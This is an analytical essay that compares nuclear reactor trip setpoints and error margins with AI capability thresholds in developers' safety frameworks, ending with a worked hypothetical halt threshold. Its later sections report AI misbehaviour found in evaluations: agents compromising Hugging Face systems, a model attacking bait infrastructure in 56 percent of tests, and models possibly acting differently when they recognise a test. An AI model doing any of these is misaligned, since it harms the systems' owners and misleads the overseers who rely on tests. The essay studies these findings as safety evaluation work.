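Suppose the random errors are 4, 3 and 2 points of rated power, and the bias is 1 point. The squares of the random errors add up to 29, which has a square root of about 5.4. Adding the bias gives a margin of about 6.4 points. With an analytical limit of 118 percent, the setpoint can be no higher than about 111.6 percent. Adding all four errors directly would give a margin of 10 points and a maximum setpoint of 108 percent, which would rule out the usual 109 percent.

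The formula also shows which improvements would reduce the margin most. Eliminating the 1-point bias would reduce it by 1 point, compared with only 0.4 points for eliminating the 2-point random error.

One source of bias is the water between the core and the flux detectors, which sit outside the reactor vessel. Colder water is denser and stops more neutrons, so the detectors read low just when a rush of cold water is raising the power. Averaging more readings from the same detectors wouldn't help, because they would all be low for the same reason.

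Square-root addition is valid only for independent errors. If the 4-point and 3-point errors both come from heat in the same instrument cabinet, they may rise together, so engineers should add them first to make 7. The margin then grows to 8.3 points and the highest setpoint falls to 109.7. The NRC allows ordinary addition, or another suitable statistical method, for errors that depend on each other or do not follow a normal distribution.

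The allowance for each random error also depends on how much data the engineers have. The 2018 standard calls for a band that contains the error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, which means the engineers must be 95 percent sure, given their limited sample, that the band captures at least 95 percent of errors. For normally distributed errors, the band extends about 2.2 standard deviations either way if they have measured 100 instruments, and about 3.4 if they have measured ten. An error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points therefore counts as 4 points with the larger sample and 6.1 with the smaller. In the example, using the smaller sample would lower the highest setpoint from 111.6 to 109.9 percent.

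When there is too little data even for that, engineers must choose a bounding value, an error they do not expect the instrument to exceed, and document their reasons. They then use it in the calculation as if it were a measured 95/95 figure. The resulting margin is only as good as those reasons, though the final number looks as precise as one based on measurements.

The NRC and the industry have long debated how to estimate an instrument's drift between calibrations. A manufacturer may promise that an instrument will drift by no more than 0.25 percent of its range in six months, while the plant calibrates it every 24 months. The total over four six-month periods is 1 percent if the drift continues in one direction, but 0.5 percent if the drift in each period is independent.

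The cautious estimate of instrument drift depends on how engineers will use it. They should lean towards the larger figure when calculating the margin, so that the setpoint is far enough from the analytical limit. They should lean towards the smaller figure when deciding how much drift a periodic test should tolerate, because a wide tolerance could hide a faulty instrument.

The NRC reports that many older plants set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of instrument error. When plants later set up formal programmes, they found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with those in their engineering calculations. Before 2018, the industry standard explained how to combine random errors but gave no criterion for how large each estimate should be.

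### Allowing for delay

After the flux reaches the analytical limit, the detector has to respond, the electronics have to process the signal, and breakers have to open before the rods start to fall. Westinghouse analyses typically allow half a second for this, and the rods then take two or three seconds to drop.

Power rising by 4 points a second will reach 120 percent before the rods move, and power rising by 20 points a second will reach 128 percent. Engineers include this overshoot when they simulate each accident, so the allowance for delay lies between the analytical limit and the safety limit. The 6.4 points in the example cover only instrument error.

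A slow channel can be unsafe even if it trips at the right reading. If the delay were a second and a half instead of half a second, the first accident would reach 124 percent before the rods moved. So Salem's specifications require its trip channels to meet stated response times as well as setpoints.

Some accidents happen too fast for a trip to stop the initial power surge, whatever its setpoint. If pressure ejects a control rod from the core, power can rise to several times its rated value in a fraction of a second. The fuel itself stops this surge, because uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting as it heats up. The trip then shuts the reactor down, but the reactor has to be designed to survive the initial surge without it.

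### Why plants use several channels

A single instrument channel can miss a real danger or trip when nothing is wrong. Adding a second channel makes one of these failures less likely but the other more likely.

Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed and a 1 percent chance of tripping falsely over some period. If either of two channels can trip the reactor, the reactor fails to trip only when both fail, a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But either channel can also cause a false trip, so the chance of a false trip nearly doubles to about 2 percent. If both channels must agree, the chance of a false trip falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of failing to trip rises to about 2 percent.

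Many pressurised water reactors use four flux channels and trip when any two signal a trip. They miss a needed trip only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability of a missed trip is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 4 in a million when p is 1 percent. A false trip needs at least two false signals, which has a probability of about 6 in 10,000 if each channel independently has a 1 percent chance of giving one.

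| Channels needed to trip | Fails to trip when needed | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Both of two | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Any two of four | 4 in 1 million | 6 in 10,000 |

The fourth channel also lets technicians test one channel while the reactor runs. If they bypass the channel under test, any two of the other three can still trip the reactor. If they put it in the tripped state instead, any one of the other three can trip the reactor, which lowers the chance of a missed trip to 1 in a million but raises the chance of a false trip to about 3 in 100.

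### When the channels fail together

These calculations assume that the channels fail independently. In practice, a single cause can make several channels fail, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, one technician may calibrate all four channels with the same faulty test equipment, or all four may contain a part with the same design flaw.

Even a small share of common causes has a large effect. Suppose 5 percent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable all four at once. The chance that all four fail together is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, about 125 times the figure for independent failures. Adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would hardly change that chance. Common causes would have to account for no more than about 1 in 2,500 channel failures to contribute as little as independent failures do.

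NUREG/CR-5500, a study for the NRC, used US operating records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate how reliably Westinghouse protection systems shut down a reactor. It estimated that the system would fail about 2 times in 100,000 demands if no operator also tripped the reactor by hand. Common-cause failures accounted for most of the estimated failure probability. The estimate covers the breakers and rods as well as the instruments. The study calculated it from failures of individual parts because the whole system fails too rarely to measure its failure rate directly.

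The best defence is equipment that doesn't share the same weakness. Pressure and temperature trips can detect some accidents that a faulty set of flux channels would miss. In 1984 the NRC also required pressurised water plants to install equipment, independent of the trip system, that starts emergency feedwater and shuts off the turbine if the reactor fails to trip.

Digital protection systems make the problem harder to analyse, since four channels running the same software can share a single bug. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that in November the NRC proposed removing language that plants had read as barring them from making digital changes to their protection systems. Digital channels can check themselves continuously and may well fail less often than analogue ones. But if all four share the same software, the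 system's failure rate can't be calculated from the failure rate of each channel alone.

### Failing towards shutdown

In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Their current passes through two breakers in series. When the trip system opens either one, the magnets lose power and the rods fall into the core under gravity, shutting down the reactor. The rods also fall without any command if a cable breaks or the supply to the magnets fails.

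The instrument channels work the same way. Each sends a steady signal while its reading is acceptable, and losing the signal counts as a vote to trip. A broken wire in one of four channels produces one vote, which alerts the operators but leaves the reactor running. A second vote trips the reactor. The designers accepted some spurious trips to make many faults harmless.

Other faults remain dangerous because they do not cut off a signal, which is what the circuit responds to. A detector can stick at a normal-looking reading, or a breaker can jam closed, as both trip breakers did at Salem in 1983.

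Designers need to know which state is safe before they can make a system fail towards it. The safe state is clear for control rods, but not for some other safety equipment. Many plants have sprays that cool the containment building after an accident, but a false start would soak equipment. Designers commonly require power to start the sprays, so a broken wire does not set them off.

### Finding faults that stay hidden

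A channel stuck at a normal reading may go unnoticed until a technician tests it. If technicians test every T years, such a fault stays hidden for an average of T/2 years. If these faults occur at an average rate of λ per year, the average probability that the channel is not working is roughly λT/2.

A channel that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years has a λ of 0.02. If tested once a year, it is out of action about 1 percent of the time, the figure used in the table. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.25 percent. If a trip needs any two of four channels, three must be out of action together to defeat it, so the more frequent testing reduces the probability of independent failures doing so by a factor of about 64. The probability of a common cause defeating the trip falls only by a factor of 4, and tests can increase it if technicians repeat the same mistake on every channel.

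In one common test, a technician feeds the channel an artificial signal and gradually raises it until the channel trips. The level at which it trips is the as-found setpoint. The technician then readjusts the channel if necessary and records the as-left setpoint. Each setpoint has its own tolerance.

Plants once judged a channel mainly by whether its as-found setpoint was below the allowable value. The NRC now puts more weight on how far the setpoint has moved. Suppose the setpoint is 109 percent, the allowable value is 111, and the expected drift is at most half a point. A channel found at 110.5 would have passed the old test, despite drifting three times the expected maximum. A channel found at 107.5 has drifted just as far, though it would trip early, which is safe for the fuel. Under the current approach, the plant must evaluate either channel immediately, before returning it to service.

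Technicians also check the flux readings against the reactor's heat output, usually every day. They calculate the heat output from the flow and temperature of the water in the plant, and adjust the flux channels if the two disagree by too much. The calculation is too slow to protect against a sudden surge, but it keeps the faster flux readings consistent with the heat that damages the fuel.

The NRC can also approve a plant's method of calculating setpoints instead of approving each value. The plant can then revise a setpoint without applying to amend its licence, as long as it follows the approved method.

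### Rules under revision

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are affected. The letter does not name the guidance documents, so the setpoint guide may be one of them.

The regulation on safety limits and automatic settings appears unchanged. The official online text, current to 9 July 2026, shows its last amendment in December 2024. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported in October that the first major reactor rule completed under the order covers a different subject, the use of test data from government reactor programmes.

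A much larger proposal is still pending. It runs to more than 550 pages and is open for comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not mention the setpoint regulation, but other changes could affect the analysis behind a setpoint. Plants could change some calculation methods without NRC review if they had a programme of an approved type for checking their models and estimating uncertainty. Applicants could also propose analysing a different accident instead of a control rod ejection. The formula for instrument error would stay the same, but the analytical limit from which engineers subtract the margin could change.

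### Conditions behind the numbers

The margin calculation works because neutron flux is a physical quantity with a known connection to heat. In an AI capability evaluation, weak elicitation acts like a bias. Engineers can add a bias to the margin if they know its size or can defend an upper bound, but an AI developer may be unable to do either.

Engineers also have a model of how rising power damages cladding, and they can test important parts of it on heated rods without damaging a reactor. The model can still be wrong, as LaSalle's stability calculation was. Instrument margin would not have corrected that mistake, because it covers only errors in the reading.

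Calibrating an instrument requires a reference that is more trustworthy than the instrument. Technicians calibrate flux channels against the daily heat calculation and test equipment of known accuracy. An AI developer has no equivalent of the heat calculation for measuring how far a score falls below what the model can do.

Finally, a trip must lead to a state that engineers know how to keep safe. Radioactive decay continues after the control rods go in, producing heat equal to about 6 percent of full power at first and about half a percent a day later. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors tripped as intended when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after the tsunami cut off cooling, which depended on pumps and electricity.

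## Choosing what an AI trigger measures

Researchers could rely on death counts, and engineers on neutron flux, because each quantity met conditions that an AI developer cannot take for granted. Those conditions give five questions to ask about any quantity before writing an AI trigger around it:

1. Would two people with the same evidence agree on the reading?
2. Has anyone tested how the quantity relates to the harm?
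3. Does anyone know how large the error can be, and in which direction?
4. Does the reading arrive before the danger has grown much further?
5. Would the quantity be the same if nobody were measuring it?

Deaths in a trial do well on all five. Doctors seldom disagree about whether a patient has died, even if they disagree about the cause. The link to harm needs no testing, because death is the harm. Random allocation gives the chance error a known distribution. Speed is the weakest point, since ILLUMINATE's board saw its figures only once a month and patients died between reviews. However, torcetrapib did not become more dangerous from month to month, and only enrolled patients took it. Counting deaths doesn't change how many there are, whereas patients who know which treatment they are getting may report pain differently, so pain would do worse on the last question.

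Neutron flux is a less direct measure of harm, but engineers have tested how the two are related and can bound the instrument's error. Only the fastest accidents develop too quickly for the trip to stop them.

| Question | Deaths in a trial | Neutron flux | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Yes, though the cause may be unclear | Yes, a percentage of rated power | Partly; key words need judgement |
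| Tested link to harm | Death is the harm | Yes, through experiments on heated rods | Weak; mostly forecasts and expert opinion |
| Known error | Yes, from random allocation | Yes, within a stated band | Partly; some ranges are very wide and some biases unknown |
| Faster than the hazard | Usually | Yes, except in the fastest accidents | Quick tests are, thorough studies are not |
| Indifferent to measurement | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

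### The wording of current thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for help with biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the model's help is compared with that of the tools available in 2021. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the threshold is "uplift" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more people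 can do with a model than without it.

All three developers describe the people the model would help, but none gives a number for how much help is too much. If 5 novices in 100 could finish the work without AI and 8 could finish it with AI, one assessor might call the help meaningful and another noise. Google's wording also requires a judgment about expected harm, which is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do. An evaluation can inform the chance of success for one kind of attempt, but someone has to estimate the rest. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

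The thresholds for automating AI research look more numerical. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity does not guarantee doubling the rate of improvement, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic settled on the rate at which models improve.

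The policy now includes an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so the pace of progress has doubled if a single year brings that much.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to cover another case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. It decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

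Even the July version depends on judgement. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, and it must be "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of it. There is no agreed scale for measuring AI progress. One of the comparison rates is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which it can't measure because it has no equivalent of a clinical trial's placebo group. In February, Anthropic had already found that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

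A more exact definition can make a trigger fire later. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI can produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The AI must also sustain this pace for several months. If OpenAI waits three months to confirm it, models will have advanced by 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but assessors would have to agree on what counts as superhuman research.

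### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that pre-set capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

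Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, since a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be little help to a novice trying to grow one. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Karnofsky had pointed out the same weakness in 2024.

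Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a wet-lab trial, in which people work with real biological materials. Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) probably describes it, since the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, helped to fund the trial in that paper.

The investigators recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. These three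 tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. To keep the comparison group free of AI, the investigators had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. The staff assessing the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes.

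The results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The investigators later pooled these tasks with two others, pipetting and measuring RNA, and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

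The trial was too small for success rates this low. The investigators had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, they would have needed about 350 people in each group.

The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. One of the investigators, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted four new frontier models released while the trial ran. Participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the treatment changed partway through, which investigators in a drug trial would try to avoid. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last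 session. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason such studies had not resolved the ambiguity.

The trial still led some people to lower their estimates of the current risk. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The investigator proposed running a similar trial about every six months, with quick tests in between. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, though later ones should be faster to set up. The plan suits only releases that a developer can partly reverse, as the investigator acknowledged. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

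### Acting on "may"

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in cybersecurity and resolved it within weeks. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that after tests over the previous few days it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it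 had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

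This evidence is much closer to the harm than a biology quiz, because a working attack on a protected system is the dangerous capability itself. But concluding that Astra met the threshold still took judgement, because OpenAI gave no number for "many" systems and its published examples involved browsers and an operating system.

OpenAI's first restrictions did not depend on that conclusion. Its written threshold is about what a model can do, but the company acted because it could not show that Astra lacked the capability. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4. A reactor channel works similarly when a lost signal counts as a vote to trip. This feature transfers well to AI because it does not require a precise reading. But once models pass every available test, developers can no longer rule out the capability for any new model, so the trigger stays on permanently and no longer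 helps distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Where the readings go wrong

Clearer wording would not have resolved these cases, because capability evaluations have several sources of error, and each needs a different remedy.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers want it to measure. Computer-based biology tests may not measure how well a model helps someone in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI greatly improved novices' performance on written questions and coding tasks, whereas Hong's trial found no clear effect on completing the laboratory work. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Even someone who succeeds in the laboratory is still far from being able to carry out an attack. In the Forecasting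 Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That link is an informed guess, whereas reactor engineers could test their limit directly by heating a rod until its cooling failed.

A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly every task, so it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI ability, has this problem. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, most of them in software, would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR warns on the page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours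 are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer with a trigger set at 24 hours could not have known whether this model had crossed it.

More long tasks would narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, as part of a larger expansion. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated.

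The choice of curve also affects the result. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives could lower the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. A 16-hour result could therefore fall to about 10 hours even if the model and its answers stayed the same. Anyone using time horizons as a trigger would have to specify the task set and the formula as well as the number of hours.

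Weak elicitation has already affected real tests. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk of greatly underestimating what its models could do was low. In the wet-lab trial, 40 percent of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it is unclear how much participants would have gained from better elicitation. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

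A model's ability also depends on its tools and on how much computing power it can use for a task. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from a version with special access to advanced cybersecurity functions, which ordinary users would not have. Google tries to test models with the software and computing power that people are likely to add later. This takes some forecasting, since outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a model most useful. A flux limit applies to one reactor with known equipment, whereas people can keep adding tools to a model after its developer has tested it.

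When tests leave the answer open, developers turn to expert judgement. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR independently assessed the public evidence and found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises with human participants. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons.

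Reactor engineers would have to widen their error band for such a small sample. A 95/95 band extends about 3.4 standard deviations either way with ten measurements, but about 9.9 with three. Although expert opinions differ from instrument readings, the comparison shows how little three people's opinions can reveal about how widely experts disagree.

METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which drew on a survey of staff about their use of AI models. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

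### Nuclear thresholds were once new too

Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed these difficulties at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants thought it would be hard to set precise probabilities for frontier AI, as nuclear power and aviation do, because the systems keep changing, have many possible uses, and have little data on past incidents. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

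The nuclear industry used reactor setpoints before its methods for calculating them were perfect, and it improved the calculations while the reactors were running. This is a good reason to think AI thresholds need not stay vague.

But nuclear engineers could build on earlier results because the physics did not change. An experiment on a heated rod still applies to rods of the same design decades later. The wet-lab trial tested models that developers had already surpassed by the time the results came out. AI thresholds could become firmer as nuclear ones did, but only with much faster measurement, results that carry over from one model to the next, or developers willing to wait.

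### Quantities that are easier to read

The computing power used in training is the easiest quantity to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the model's behaviour cannot affect it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, depends on such thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

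Compute is only loosely connected to harm. In 2025, OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. A new model below a compute limit may therefore be more dangerous than an older one above it. Compute is more useful for deciding when to test. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains in efficiency, or after six months of improvements made after the main training run.

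Confirmed security violations are much closer to the harm. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can recognise a break-in as a reason to stop without a theory of AI capabilities. OpenAI has since introduced a rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

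This rule resembles a reactor trip more closely than any of the capability thresholds do, because it has a defined event, a deadline and a default action. But it acts late, since the model may already have crossed the boundary when the alarm sounds. It would also miss a highly capable model that behaves well inside the company and becomes dangerous only when someone steals or misuses it.

Safeguard tests can give a warning before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could set a minimum refusal rate and hold back any model that falls below it. The rate is easy to calculate, but it covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and a real attacker needs just one that works. It also doesn't measure how much harm a model could do, so a weak model with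 poor safeguards could fail the test while posing little threat.

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty about how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI also placed models in a simulated environment with bait systems to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. If Astra had taken 100 independent tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

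These quantities and capability tests have different weaknesses, so a developer can combine them, much as a reactor's pressure and temperature trips back up its flux channels. Compute can determine when the next test is due, and a security violation can stop work on a model that the tests wrongly cleared. The most exact trigger for capability is a score on a named test. The developer should fix the tasks, tools, computing budget and number of attempts in advance, and treat a missing or unclear result as if it had crossed the threshold.

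## Setting the AI threshold and its margin

Once a developer has fixed the test, it has to decide which score is too high. At every check, it could halt a model that is still safe or continue with one that has become dangerous. Guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely, so the developer has to decide which is worse before choosing a threshold.

### Which mistake to guard against

A trial's boundary for benefit guards against stopping by mistake. Statisticians assume that the drug does nothing, and the trial continues until the data make that assumption hard to believe. A developer that copied this approach would assume that its model was below the limit and halt only when the whole confidence interval was above that limit.

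A danger trigger needs the opposite assumption, that the model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. The developer continues only if the upper confidence bound on the model's capability is below the limit.

The choice matters a lot when the measure is imprecise. METR reports that confidence intervals on time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, often extend a factor of two in each direction. If the limit is L, a developer using the trial's approach would continue until its estimate reached 2L. With the burden of proof reversed, it would halt at L/2, which is eight months earlier if time horizons double every four months.

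The two approaches also create different incentives for testing. If the interval widened to a factor of four, the first developer could continue to 4L, while the second would have to halt at L/4. Poor tests therefore let the first developer train for longer, while the second has a reason to improve its tests because a narrower interval delays its halt.

Regulators already reverse the burden of proof in some medical safety decisions. In 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the upper confidence bound on the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was below 1.8. A harmless drug could fail this test if its trial was small, because small trials give wide confidence intervals. The company then had to collect more data.

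Anthropic's policy in 2025 worked in a similar way. It required stricter safeguards for models that had reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained, for models it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic applied this to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold for help with weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it switched them on and kept testing. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold, so the test results still distinguished the two models.

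Anthropic gave no number for "sufficiently far", so the decision rested on judgement. Applying the safeguards unnecessarily would also have done fairly little harm. They used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Halting a training run is far more disruptive, so a developer will be more tempted to demand proof of danger first.

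Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold can also become too difficult to be useful. When this happened with Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, the company committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than relying on its assessments alone.

### From the limit to the threshold

Consider a hypothetical developer that wants to halt before its model's time horizon reaches L. Here L plays the part of a reactor's safety limit, so the margin below it has to cover delay as well as error. All the inputs are assumptions:

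- Capability doubles every four months.
- The developer tests every two months, takes a month to run and analyse the tests, and needs another month to decide and stop training.
- The reading may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.
- Weak elicitation may make the model look less capable by a further factor of 1.5.

If the model crosses the threshold just after a test, it keeps improving for four months before the halt takes effect. Its capability doubles in that time, so the threshold can be no higher than L/2, even with perfect tests.

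The two errors lower the threshold further. They multiply the reading instead of adding to it, so the developer has to take logarithms before using the reactor engineers' formula. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. If both errors were random, they would combine as √(0.405² + 0.405²) = 0.573, which corresponds to a factor of 1.77. The threshold would then be L/(2 × 1.77), or about 0.28L.

Weak elicitation is a bias, however, so the developer should apply it in full:

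threshold = L/(2 × 1.5 × 1.5) = L/4.5 ≈ 0.22L

| Allowance | Assumed factor | Threshold so far | Time before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth during the delay | 2 | 0.50L | 4 months |
| Measurement error | 1.5 | 0.33L | 6.3 months |
| Weak elicitation | 1.5 | 0.22L | 8.7 months |

Treating the elicitation shortfall as random would delay the halt by about six weeks. If L is 40 hours, a working week for a human expert, the correct threshold is 8 hours and 53 minutes.

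The developer should compare its central estimate with this threshold. Comparing the upper confidence bound with it would count the measurement error twice.

Of the 8.7 months, four cover the delay and the other 4.7 allow for error. The developer gives up those 4.7 months of training even when its reading was right. In that case, a model that had just reached the threshold would be at only 0.44L when training stopped four months later.

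Shortening the delay is a good way to recover some of this time. Cutting it from four months to one would raise the threshold to 0.37L, while perfect elicitation would raise it only to 0.33L. The two-month wait between tests is easier to reduce than the month for testing and analysis, which is already fairly realistic, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation.

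### How well the assumptions hold up

Some evidence supports the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or every 197 days over the whole period it had studied. The table shows how the threshold changes with the doubling time if the other assumptions stay the same.

| Doubling time | Growth during a four-month delay | Threshold | Time before the limit |
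|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 0.18L | 7.5 months |
| 4 months | 2 times | 0.22L | 8.7 months |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 1.9 times | 0.23L | 9.0 months |
| 6.5 months (METR, whole period) | 1.5 times | 0.29L | 11.6 months |

Faster growth lowers the threshold but also shortens the time before the limit, because a rapidly improving model takes fewer months to advance by the size of a given error.

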